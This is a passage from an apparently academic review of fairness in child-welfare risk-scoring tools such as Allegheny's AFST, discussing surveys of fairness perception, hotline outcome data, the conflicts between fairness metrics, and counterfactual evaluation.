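Some participants called a prediction unfair when they meant that it was wrong. One student objected to a low-risk prediction for a child whose only parent was accused of substance abuse. When the interviewer asked whether she was comparing the case with a similar one, she said she just thought it was unfair because the child had nobody else at home. Her complaint is about a possible false negative, and it would be a mistake to record it as a judgment that two similar families were treated differently. An interviewer can usually separate the two by asking, "Which other family did the tool treat better?" If the participant can't describe one, the answer belongs with complaints about the tool's errors.

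The father also found pairs with many differences "tricky" and said they would be easier if only one fact changed at a time. Cheng and colleagues did not measure mental effort, so they can't say how many answers it affected. A county could find out by showing six of the pairs again later in the session with the left and right cases swapped. Someone who picks at random among "A", "B" and "the same" has less than a 2% chance of repeating at least five of the six answers. If a screener's answers change the second time for pairs with five differences but not for those with two, the researcher should drop the harder pairs.

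Repetition of this kind is a better test than agreement between different types of question. Cheng and colleagues noticed that people's views on group criteria often matched their choices between cases, and suggested that both came from existing beliefs about fairness. For example, one student gave younger children priority in the case comparisons, and later rejected statistical parity for age because of those choices. But she had compared the cases shortly before being asked about groups, so her second answer may have come from her first rather than from an existing belief.

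### Whether people can apply the rule

Clear wording does not guarantee that people can use a rule. Saha, Schumann and colleagues tested this with online surveys of American adults in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020). In the main survey, 349 people read about a hiring manager who had to follow a fairness rule. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four rules: statistical parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equalized odds. Participants then answered nine questions that tested whether they could apply the rule, for instance by working out how many of 200 women applicants must get offers if the manager makes offers to 10 of 100 men.

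After the researchers dropped questions that did not fit with the rest, the average score was 53%, only somewhat better than the 38% to 44% that guessing would have produced, depending on the rule. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

Participants scored lowest on the false negative rule, 11 points below statistical parity. Part of that gap may come from the test itself. Only four questions remained for this rule, and half of them were multiple choice, where guessing is less likely to succeed. Guessing alone would create a gap of about 5 points. The hiring example probably lowered scores too, because several participants could not see why a manager would turn down qualified applicants. Screeners may find false negatives easier to grasp, since they already worry about missing a child at risk, but Saha and colleagues did not test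 anyone in that line of work.

Most participants said they were confident that they could apply the rule, but in the main survey the confident ones scored no higher than the rest, so asking people whether they understood was not a useful check. Half of the participants also admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness when they answered. These people were less able to explain the rule but did not dislike it more than others did, so it seems more likely that they were confused by the rule than that they were protesting against it.

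People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less. The correlation was 0.11, so comprehension accounts for about 1% of the variation in liking. An earlier survey of 147 people by the same team found a similar pattern. Those who disagreed with statistical parity averaged 7.0 correct answers out of 9, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. A county should be a little wary of a criterion that is popular mainly with people who haven't shown they can apply it.

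A check of three or four minutes, before any questions of opinion, would catch the worst misunderstandings. Suppose the rule is "among families whose children stay at home, the tool must flag the same share of Black and White families". The interviewer could ask:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 200 Black families and 100 White families stay together. The tool flags 40 of these Black families. How many of these White families must it flag? | 20 |
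| True or false: the tool must flag the same share of all Black and all White families in the reports. | False |
| True or false: the tool could follow the rule and still miss a larger share of the endangered children in one group. | True |
| True or false: the rule guarantees that two families with similar facts get the same score. | False |
| What does the rule require, in your own words? | Any answer that compares shares among families who stay together |

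The last question is worth the extra minute because, in the main survey, people who explained their rule correctly scored 83% on average, compared with 58% for those who got it partly right. The interviewer should also tell people that they can give their opinions afterwards, as Saha and colleagues did, so that they don't answer with the rule they would prefer. Anyone who makes a mistake should hear the explanation again and have another try. Excluding them would mostly remove people with less schooling, including some of the parents the county had worked hard to recruit.

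### Why a different task produced a different favourite

The crowd workers who preferred statistical parity had a quite different task from the child-welfare participants. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 people to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each test showed ten invented people, labeled by race and gender, with each person's true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. Participants picked the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why. Software chose each new test based on a participant's earlier answers, to identify within 20 tests which of four fairness definitions best matched that person's choices.

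Statistical parity matched 80% of participants in the crime task and 73% in the cancer task, and no other definition matched more than 4%. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

One possible reason is that statistical parity is the easiest of the four to check by eye. A participant only has to count the predictions for each group and can ignore what actually happened, as in the complaint that an algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend. To compare false negative rates, the participant must first find the people in each group who did reoffend. With ten people spread over four combinations of race and gender, a group may have only one such person.

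Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule out ease of counting as an explanation by running a version that calculated the disparities for participants. Statistical parity matched the answers of 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. They describe this as majority support, although 9 of 20 is less than half. The crime result therefore looks fairly solid, but ease of counting may explain some of the cancer result.

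The two algorithms in each test also had equal overall accuracy, so nobody had to give up accuracy for fairness, the trade-off that troubled many of the child-welfare participants. When the researchers asked about that trade-off separately, people gave accuracy more weight if errors could lead to a death or a longer jail term. Equalized odds was not among the four definitions. The study asked a different question from the 2021 interviews, so its result doesn't really contradict them, and a county should not use either to predict what its own screeners will say.

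Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies of this kind assume people are good judges of what is fair and treat their opinions as a "ground truth". Screeners and parents can be wrong about fairness even when they understand the question. A comprehension check makes it more likely that an answer expresses the person's own view, but a county still needs reasons for adopting that view.

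### What happened at the Allegheny hotline

The largest body of evidence about conduct comes from Allegheny County. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used records from the AFST's first two years to compare the score alone with the workers' decisions. The 20% and 9% figures for the racial disparity in screening come from this comparison. The researchers also watched screeners at work and interviewed them, and concluded that workers had narrowed the gap by assessing each report as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes its developers had chosen, but the workers had other outcomes in mind when they made decisions.

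Some narrowing would occur even if the workers had no insight at all. Suppose that a score would screen in 60% of Black children and 40% of White children, and that workers follow it half the time and otherwise toss a coin:

Black children: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55%

White children: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 45%

The gap falls from 20 points to 10, about as much as it did in Allegheny.

A technical fault provides better evidence of the workers' judgment. For a time, the software displayed wrong scores for some reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners' decisions generally moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Screeners who ignored scores at random would not have shown that pattern.

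Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the score alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the AFST to work without people. They are right that the comparison doesn't measure the tool's effect, but it does address some critics' fear that an agency might one day automate screening to save money.

To measure the tool's effect, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after its introduction:

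change = (Black rate − White rate, after) − (Black rate − White rate, before)

The 3.3-point fall in the racial gap comes from this calculation, which assumes that the two screen-in rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. The largest change was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. Most of these reports fall under the high-risk protocol, so the gap narrowed most where screeners had the least discretion. This counts against crediting the workers alone. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in the first year and then rebounded, but among the highest scores the improvement lasted.

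These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues from 2022. In both, the racial gap was somewhat smaller when workers used the tool than in their earlier decisions without it, and the score alone would apparently have produced the largest gap.

The effect on removals is less certain. Relative to abuse reports, which the score can't affect, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, but the estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

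Whether the tool reduced disparities in errors depends on which errors one counts. The rates that Rittenhouse and colleagues report allow a comparison of the gaps:

| Outcome of neglect reports | White, before and after | Black, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a court removed a child within six months | 1.50%, 1.17% | 3.02%, 2.70% | 1.52, 1.53 points |
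| Screened in, with no removal within six months | 37.0%, 35.6% | 42.8%, 41.2% | 5.8, 5.6 points |
| Screened in, with no allegation confirmed | 21.7%, 17.8% | 24.8%, 20.2% | 3.1, 2.4 points |

Every rate fell for both groups, but the gap in missed children did not shrink. Reports involving Black children were about twice as likely to be in the first row before the tool, and 2.3 times as likely afterwards. These figures appear to be shares of all neglect reports, so we can't tell from them whether the decisions met equalized odds. A higher rate of removals among Black families would also widen the gap in missed children, even if screeners treated everyone alike. Still, a parent who cares about equal visits and a former foster child who cares about missed danger could disagree about whether the same hotline had become more equal.

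The county's own evaluation, which Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince carried out under contract in 2019, found something similar. As Cheng and colleagues summarized it in 2022, the tool reduced the racial disparity in screen-in rates but possibly worsened the disparity in accuracy. Decisions became more accurate for children the county screened in, and perhaps slightly less accurate for those it screened out. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that the gain in accuracy was mainly for White children, and that the 17-month follow-up limited the evaluation's power to detect effects.

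The researchers' ties to the tool and the county matter here. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, built the AFST, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. Their conclusion favours the tool, although they also published the figures that complicate that conclusion. The 2022 team did not build the AFST but depended on the county for data and access. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince were outsiders, but the county had hired them.

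### What caseworkers said about scores they disliked

Interviews about past decisions depend on memory. Eiermann and colleagues could avoid this because Douglas County filmed its team meetings, and 41 of the 52 recordings were usable. None of the researchers had helped develop the tool. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and those with access were supposed to reach a view before looking at it. Caseworkers spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

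When a score conflicted with their view, caseworkers said that it gave too much weight to old records, exaggerated factors such as alcohol, or ignored the family's circumstances. These objections, if sound, also apply to many scores that agree with a team's decision, but the researchers never saw a team question such a score. Caseworkers also tended to ignore scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". Some caseworkers misunderstood what the tool used. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

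This makes it hard to infer their principles from their complaints. One team screened out a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. These caseworkers may believe that old allegations should count for little, or they may have been defending a decision they had already made. An interviewer could find out by asking about a family whose score is low only because nobody has reported it before. Caseworkers who give little weight to old allegations should also doubt that having none shows the family is safe.

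The Douglas County data showed no significant link between scores and decisions, but they can't rule out a substantial effect. The estimated coefficient was −0.02 per point of score, with a standard error of 0.04. Over ten points, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of more than 60% in the odds of an investigation to a rise of nearly 80%. The transcripts are better evidence that scores rarely changed anyone's mind, though the caseworkers knew about the cameras and the tool was new to them.

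Scores seem to have had more influence elsewhere. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that in Grimon and Mills's Colorado experiment, access to a score reduced racial disparities in agency contact, although only 4% of the children were Black. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmations of maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1% after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children.

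### When words and decisions don't match

Suppose a screener says that families in the same situation should get the same response, but the hotline's records show more visits to Black families than to White families with the same score. Before the AFST, that gap was 6 points in Allegheny. Several explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for her criterion.

A screener who endorses equal treatment may not mean it, because it is a safe thing to endorse in front of a researcher, especially one who reports to her employer. The county could ask half of the screeners in an interview and the other half on an anonymous form. If support is much lower on the form, some of the support in the interviews was for show, and the county should discount it.

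She may have meant her criterion but been unable to act on it. A supervisor makes the final decision, the software imposes defaults, and on a busy evening there may be no time to call a teacher or a grandmother. The county can compare her recommendations with the supervisor's decisions, and her conduct on busy shifts with her conduct on quiet ones. If she departs from her criterion only on busy shifts, the criterion still stands and the county has a staffing problem.

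Or she may know something that she can't put into words. A screener who has heard thousands of callers may recognize a dangerous report without being able to say which detail gave it away. To test this, the county could take reports with the same score that supervisors screened out, and compare those she wanted to investigate with those she wanted to close. If the first group later has more injuries treated in hospital, her judgment contained information that the score lacked. No investigator visited either group, so investigations can't explain the difference, but the test is imperfect because supervisors don't overrule screeners at random. If she passes it, her stated rule is incomplete, and the researcher should go back to her with pairs of real cases.

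A sincere person can also treat groups differently without noticing. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap in screen-in rates for each of 29 screeners. Several had large gaps before the tool was introduced, and the differences between screeners narrowed afterwards. Some of the original spread probably came from chance or from differences in the reports screeners received, because a screener needed only 20 reports in each period to be included and the hotline does not seem to assign reports at random. But it would be surprising if these factors explained all of it.

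A county can't easily check one screener's conduct against her words. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap when about 45% of reports are screened in, it needs this many reports from each racial group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.06² ≈ 1,080

Allegheny received 11,751 neglect reports in 2017, or about 510 for each of its 23 screeners. Collecting enough reports to check one screener's decisions would take more than four years, and by then the tool and the rules would have changed. The whole unit receives that many reports in about ten weeks, so the county should compare the unit's criteria with its decisions and not rank individual screeners. None of the studies above asked screeners for a fairness criterion and then checked the same people's decisions against it.

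### Evaluating the score and the decision

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues argued that the fairness of the whole decision process matters, not only the model's. Later evidence from Allegheny supports them. In Douglas County, a fairer model might have made little difference to families because caseworkers rarely changed a decision after seeing a score.

An evaluator who checks only the decisions can miss a problem with the tool that workers are currently correcting. If a child dies after a supervisor overrules a high score, and other supervisors become afraid to overrule high scores, decisions will move towards the scores. The racial gap in decisions will also move towards the gap in the scores, even though the model hasn't changed. Applying a default to more cases, as Allegheny did with its low-risk protocol, can have a similar effect.

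A county should measure both the model and the decisions made with it, separately for reports where the software sets a default and reports where it doesn't. It should also sort practitioners' fairness criteria by whether they apply to the model or to decisions. Calibration, for example, applies to the model. If a screener wants two families with a score of 16 to have the same chance of a visit, that criterion applies to decisions, and the county could meet it even with a badly calibrated model.

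The decisions also need a baseline from before the tool existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues got one by using the third version of the AFST to score reports dating back to January 2013. A county about to adopt a tool can do the same if it keeps its old records, including what screeners decided before they saw any scores.

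## Turning stated criteria into evaluation metrics

Suppose a screener says, "We shouldn't pick on poor families." One analyst might check whether the tool flags families on public assistance more often than other families. Another might make the same comparison only among families whose children turned out to be safe. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, and the screener's statement could mean either. A county therefore needs a fixed procedure for turning such statements into metrics, and it should write down every choice so that the screener can correct it.

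### From a sentence to a formula

The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether the thing at stake is a benefit or a harm.
2. Name the groups to compare.
3. Say which cases count as alike.
4. Choose the recorded outcome that will show whether a flag was right.
5. Write the metric.
6. Set a tolerance, meaning the largest gap or error rate the county will accept.

If a flag leads to harm, such as a needless visit, the metric should count false positives. If it leads to help, the metric should count people who needed help and didn't get it. For programs that offer assistance, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) recommends comparing recall, the share of people in need whom the model flags. An investigator's visit can harm or help a family, so a hotline usually needs both metrics.

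Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that most research considers one attribute at a time. Separate comparisons by race and by sex can miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups, such as Black women. A metric can also miss unfairness in how people came to be scored. For example, comparing only reported families cannot show whether neighbours are too quick to report Black families.

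Each common metric already implies a choice for the third step, deciding which children count as alike. Under statistical parity, all reported children count as alike. Under equalized odds, it is children with the same outcome, and under calibration, children with the same score.

The tolerance has to be larger than the gaps chance produces. With 1,000 safe families in each group and false positive rates near 25%, a gap of up to 3.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A county that wants to enforce a 2-point tolerance needs about 3,600 safe families in each group.

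### Five statements

The table applies the procedure to five statements, worded as a screener might put them. The tolerances are only examples.

| Statement | Who is compared | Metric | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If nothing is wrong at home, being Black shouldn't make a visit more likely." | Black and White families with neglect reports, no confirmed allegation and no removal within two years | Share of these families that got a visit | 4 points |
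| "We can't miss babies who are too young to tell anyone." | Children under three whom a court removes within two years, by race | Share whom the tool did not flag | At most 10% in each group |
| "A 16 should mean the same for every family." | Black and White children with the same score | Removal rate at each score | 5 points |
| "Having four kids close together doesn't make you dangerous." | Children in families with more than three children, and children in smaller families with the same displayed score | Removal rate per child at each score | At most 5 points lower in large families |
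| "Every family should get enough of somebody's time." | Families under investigation | None for the model | None for the model |

The first statement is about visits, so the metric has to use the hotline's decisions and not the tool's flags.

The statement about babies becomes a false negative rate for a subgroup:

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, age under 3, G = a) ≤ 0.10 for every group a

This criterion sets a ceiling on the miss rate, which a tool could meet by flagging every baby, so the county should also limit the share of babies that the tool flags. Small numbers also make the miss rate hard to estimate. If a court removed 40 Black children under three and the tool missed 8 of them, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The county may have to pool several years of reports before it can tell whether the tool meets the ceiling.

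The complaint about large families comes from a study by Bosk that Keddell (2019) summarizes in *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection*. Child welfare workers there thought that statistical tools overestimated risk by penalizing parents for having more than three children, or children born close together. The AFST's display could add to this problem, because the screener sees only the highest score in the family. A quarter of child records score 16 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with one child would have a 25% chance of showing such a score, and a family with four children would have a chance of

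1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the real difference is smaller, but it goes in the same direction. If children in large families are removed less often than other children with the same displayed score, the workers are right that the score overstates their risk. If not, some workers may still object to counting family size at all. The county could adopt a rule excluding it from the model without any outcome data.

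Model metrics can't capture the last statement because they are calculated from scores, outcomes and groups, none of which includes an investigator's hours. Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard evaluations assess each decision separately and add up the results, which assumes that a decision about one family doesn't affect another. The New Zealand social workers' accounts of their caseloads suggest that in a busy office it does. The county can measure the agency instead, for example by the share of families that an investigator sees within ten days, broken down by race and caseload. Before lowering the threshold, it can also calculate how many extra visits the change would cause.

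### Why the criteria exclude each other

When groups have different base rates, a county usually cannot meet every criterion that its staff and parents support, because the criteria conflict mathematically. Take two invented groups, C and D, with 1,000 referrals each and one child per referral. Courts later remove 200 children in group C and 100 in group D, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the removed children and 20% of the other children.

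The table shows the result, followed by two alternatives for group D in which the tool still catches 70 of the 100 removed children:

| | Removed and flagged | Not removed but flagged | False positive rate | Share of group flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 140 | 160 | 20% | 30% | 46.7% |
| Group D, equal error rates | 70 | 180 | 20% | 25% | 28% |
| Group D, equal precision | 70 | 80 | 8.9% | 15% | 46.7% |
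| Group D, equal flagging | 70 | 230 | 25.6% | 30% | 23.3% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so equal precision means the same thing as predictive parity. Each alternative for group D meets one criterion and fails the other two.

The reason is easier to see in general terms. Let p be the base rate, TPR the share of removed children whom the tool catches, and FPR the false positive rate. The share of a group that the tool flags is

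p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the difference in flagging is

(p for C − p for D) · (TPR − FPR) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 points

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool flags removed children no more often than other children, which would make the tool useless.

For precision, written PPV, divide the correct flags by all flags:

PPV = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

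Solving for the false positive rate gives the formula that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, with 1 − FNR in place of TPR:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

If group D had group C's precision, its false positive rate would be (0.1/0.9) × (0.533/0.467) × 0.7, or 8.9%. When precision and the catch rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p). The two groups can then have equal false positive rates only if their base rates are equal, the tool catches nobody, or the tool has no false positives.

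A developer can't reach 8.9% by moving group D's threshold alone, because with a higher threshold the tool would also miss more children. The model would have to become more accurate for group D. The county could instead make the tool stricter for group C until that group's false positive rate also fell to 8.9%. At the same precision, the tool would then flag only 31% of the removed children in group C, down from 70%. Chouldechova found a similar tradeoff in the Florida data on COMPAS. Matching Black defendants' false positive rate to White defendants' at equal precision would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

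Tolerances reduce the conflict. If the county accepts precision 10 points lower in group D, the tool can keep its catch rate there with a false positive rate of 13.4%, closer to group C's 20%. Chouldechova also found that allowing even a small difference in precision left a wide range of error rates to choose from.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, without any threshold. They asked for three things: calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. Call these two averages x and y, with scores written as probabilities. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

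p · x + (1 − p) · y = p, which gives (1 − p) · y = p · (1 − x)

In group C, y must equal (1 − x)/4, and in group D it must equal (1 − x)/9. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. The AFST's scores are ranks, but the argument still applies if an evaluator replaces each rank with the removal rate observed at that score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their theorem applies to human judgments of risk as well as algorithms, so a county would still face the conflict if it stopped using the tool.

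### The same conflict in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County began testing a risk model at three regional offices in August 2021. *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2022) describes the child welfare department's use of the model as part of an effort to give extra support to high-stakes investigations. The model does not decide which families to investigate. Two of the AFST's builders also worked on the project and co-wrote its methodology report, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022).

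The county set the threshold for extra support at the top 10% of scores. A fairness analysis at that threshold found that the model was well calibrated and met predictive parity, but that its error rates were unequal:

| | Black children | Hispanic children | White children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 22% | 16% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 5.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| False negative rate | 50.4% | 58.4% | 54.9% |

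If the removal rates apply to the same referrals, these figures imply that the model flagged about 15% of the Black children and 9% of the children in each other group. Between 72% and 75% of the flags were correct in every group. Under the formula, if precision and catch rates were equal across groups, the difference in removal rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White one. The actual ratio was 2.1, so removal rates account for much of the gap but not all.

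Which gap matters more depends on how a flag affects families. If families benefit from the extra support, the main concern should be that the model misses more of the Hispanic children whom courts later remove. If the support brings closer scrutiny and a greater chance of losing a child, the false positive rate among Black families is the bigger concern. The county can't tell which is true without finding out what happened to the families it flagged.

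### What it cost to equalize errors in New Zealand

The New Zealand thesis *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models* (Barmomanesh, 2025) shows what happens when a developer forces groups' error rates closer together. Barmomanesh used linked government records on about 54,000 children reported to the child protection agency. The models predicted whether the agency would record a further care and protection concern within four years. Barmomanesh included ethnicity among the predictors so that the training could correct for it, and tested the models on 16,233 children whose records were not used in training.

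An ordinary logistic regression did fairly well on some criteria. It ranked Māori and non-Māori children about equally accurately and was roughly calibrated, although among children with the lowest scores, 30% of Māori children and 25% of the others had a later concern. But it flagged 77% of Māori children and 48% of the others, with very different error rates. Barmomanesh then trained a second model with constraints on the gaps in flagging and errors:

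| | Share caught of children with a later concern | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Māori, ordinary model | 86% | 62% |
| Non-Māori, ordinary model | 64% | 32% |
| Māori, constrained model | 80% | 52% |
| Non-Māori, constrained model | 74% | About 43% |

The last figure follows from the ratio of false positive rates that Barmomanesh reports. Overall accuracy stayed at 67%, but the model constrained for fairness missed more Māori children with a later concern and wrongly flagged more non-Māori children. Its calibration between the two groups also got worse, as expected from the arithmetic.

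Comparing only Māori and non-Māori children would also hide how the constraints affected Pacific children, whom Barmomanesh counted as non-Māori. Their false positive rate rose from 44% to 56%, but the model also caught 77% of the Pacific children with a later concern, up from 67%. A Pacific parent might accept more false positives in exchange for that improvement.

Barmomanesh set the tolerance using the "80% rule", which requires the smaller rate to be at least 80% of the larger. The constrained model passes with false positive rates of 52% and 43%, a gap of nine percentage points. The Los Angeles model would fail with rates of 5.4% and 2.6%, even though the gap is less than three points. Because the rule allows a wider gap when errors are common than when they are rare, a county should check how many families the rates represent before adopting it.

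The thesis also compares the constrained model with the agency's own intake decisions. The model caught 77% of the children with a later concern, while the agency caught 62%. Its false positive rate was also higher, at 47% compared with 42%. But the model would have sent on 64% of the reports, while staff sent on 53%, so some of its advantage comes from flagging more families. A fairer test would set the threshold so that the model also flagged 53%.

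### Equal agreement with past removals

All of these metrics treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If that outcome is removal by a court, equal error rates mean the tool's predictions match past removals equally well in each group, but they don't show that the tool is equally good at finding children in danger.

Suppose two more groups of 1,000 children each include 100 who are in danger. In group J, courts remove 80 of the children in danger and 80 who are safe. In group K, they remove 60 of the children in danger and 20 who are safe. A tool that predicts removals perfectly makes no errors in either group when it is scored against removals, so it meets equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. When it is scored against danger, the same tool misses 20% of the endangered children in group J and 40% in group K, and it wrongly flags 8.9% of the safe children in J and 2.2% in K. The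 base rates of removal, 16% in J and 8% in K, also make it look as if children in group J are in more danger, when only the courts' behaviour differs.

Allegheny County has already dropped one label partly for this sort of reason. The first version of the AFST predicted both removal and whether someone would report the child again. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) explain in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* that predicting repeat reports gave high scores to children in custody disputes, where people call repeatedly about the same issue. It also tended to over-represent Black children, because racial bias affected who got reported. The second version predicted only removal.

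A county can compute the same metric with several labels, such as removal, a confirmed allegation and hospital treatment for an injury. If the gap between groups is in the same direction each time, one agency's habits are less likely to explain it. If the direction changes, the county should report all the results and ask practitioners which outcome is closest to what they meant.

### Families nobody visited

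Removal is also a flawed label because, after the hotline closes a report, a court is unlikely to remove the child unless someone reports the family again. Some children in danger will therefore appear in the records as correct screen-outs. Visits also distort the records. If a visit leads to night-time child care for the family and nobody reports them again, a standard evaluation counts the high score as a false positive, though it may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the visit. If Black families get more visits, this can raise their measured false positive rate even when the tool is equally accurate for everyone.

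Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose defining the outcome as what would happen if the hotline closed the report. Call this Y⁰. The metrics keep their usual form:

- counterfactual false positive rate: P(F = 1 | Y⁰ = 0)
- counterfactual false negative rate: P(F = 0 | Y⁰ = 1)
- counterfactual precision: P(Y⁰ = 1 | F = 1)

Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a family that got a visit, so it has to be estimated. The researchers used a new report within six months as the outcome. Let m be the predicted chance of a new report without a visit, and e the predicted chance that the hotline screens the report in. T is 1 if the hotline did so and 0 if it did not, and Y is 1 if a new report followed. Each report then contributes

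m + (1 − T)/(1 − e) · (Y − m)

A report with m = 0.30 and e = 0.75 contributes 0.30 if the hotline screened it in. If the hotline closed it, it contributes 3.1 when a new report followed and −0.9 when none did. The closed report gets a weight of four because it also represents three similar reports that led to visits. These figures mean nothing individually, but their average over many reports estimates the share that would have led to a new report if closed. The average over flagged reports in each racial group gives that group's counterfactual precision. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either prediction, m or e, comes from a correct model.

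Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They compared an ordinary model with a counterfactual one, trained to predict new reports if no one visited the family. The ordinary model looked better under the standard evaluation, and the counterfactual model seemed badly calibrated by race. The counterfactual evaluation reversed both findings. The ordinary model underestimated risk for both Black and White children because it had learned from families the agency had already helped. If each model flagged half of the calls, the ordinary one would have screened out nearly 50% of the children later placed in foster care, compared with 27% for the counterfactual one.

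Ordinary fairness corrections can therefore do harm. In simulated data, the researchers took a model whose counterfactual errors were the same in two groups and adjusted it to equalize the observed errors. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without help, the average shortfall in the score rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group that had received more help and 0.64 in the group that had received less, so the correction did more harm to the group already at a disadvantage.

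The method rests on assumptions that a hotline may not meet. The records must include everything that influences both the screener's decision and the later outcome, and no test can confirm that they do. Coston and colleagues had the workers' ratings of risk and danger, which helps, but a caller's hesitation may not be in the file. A visit to one family must not affect another family's outcome, which is doubtful when staff are overworked. Every report must also have had some chance of being closed. The label, a new report within six months, is much the same one that Allegheny County dropped. The method corrects for the effect of visits but not for any racial bias in reporting.

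These metrics differ from counterfactual fairness, which many of the credit participants chose and which tests whether a prediction would change if a fact about the person changed. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that counterfactual fairness with respect to race is a poor guide for screening. A worker has to act if a child is in danger, and it would be wrong to base that decision on the danger the child would face had they lived their whole life as a member of another race.

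### Whether the records can support a fairness claim at all

Keddell makes a more fundamental objection: the records that a county would use to test a tool come from the system under suspicion, so no calculation on them can show that the tool is fair. She begins with who appears in the records. Among New Zealand children born in 1998, the agency had confirmed abuse for 10%. A more representative long-term study in the same country found that 10% of children had definitely suffered abuse and another 27% probably had.

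Missing cases would do less harm if they were spread evenly, but Keddell cites evidence that they are not. In a study of detained American youths by Swahn and colleagues, similar shares of each group said they had suffered abuse, but court records of it were much more common for Black youths:

| | Reported abuse themselves | Had a court record of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Black youths | 83% | 19% |
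| White youths | 86% | 12% |
| Hispanic youths | 79% | 7% |

A tool trained on such records could rate Black children as riskier although abuse was about equally common in all three groups. Detained youths are an unusual sample, and people's own accounts can be wrong, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem at a hotline. But they do show that recorded base rates can differ between groups even when abuse is equally common.

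The labels are also agency decisions. In one New Zealand study, the local office was the fourth strongest of 15 predictors of whether the agency confirmed abuse, even with other variables controlled for. If the hotline closes a report and the abuse continues unseen, the closure looks correct in the records used to train the next version of the model.

Keddell applies this to the county's 2019 evaluation of the AFST. The evaluation counted a screen-in as correct if a caseworker later opened a case. The share of correct screen-ins stayed at 47% for Black children and rose from 39% to 46% for White children, bringing the two groups close to predictive parity. The caseworkers knew that the hotline had screened the family in, and any racial bias in their decisions would affect the measure. Keddell calls it circular to test the tool for bias using decisions that may be biased too.

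The best reply is that a county has to decide with or without a tool, and the data don't have to be as good to compare the two approaches as to declare either one fair. Keddell herself says that human decisions share many of these problems. Some comparisons don't need an outcome measure. In 2019 she complained that the evaluation left out how the tool had changed the shares of Black and White children whom the hotline screened in. Rittenhouse and colleagues have since reported that change, the 3.3-point fall in the racial gap. Their comparison of error rates before and after the tool does depend on removals, but if the records were equally distorted in both periods, much of the distortion should cancel out. Hospital injuries are another check, because hospitals treat children whether or not the agency has visited. They are less useful for neglect, which is what most discretionary reports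 allege.

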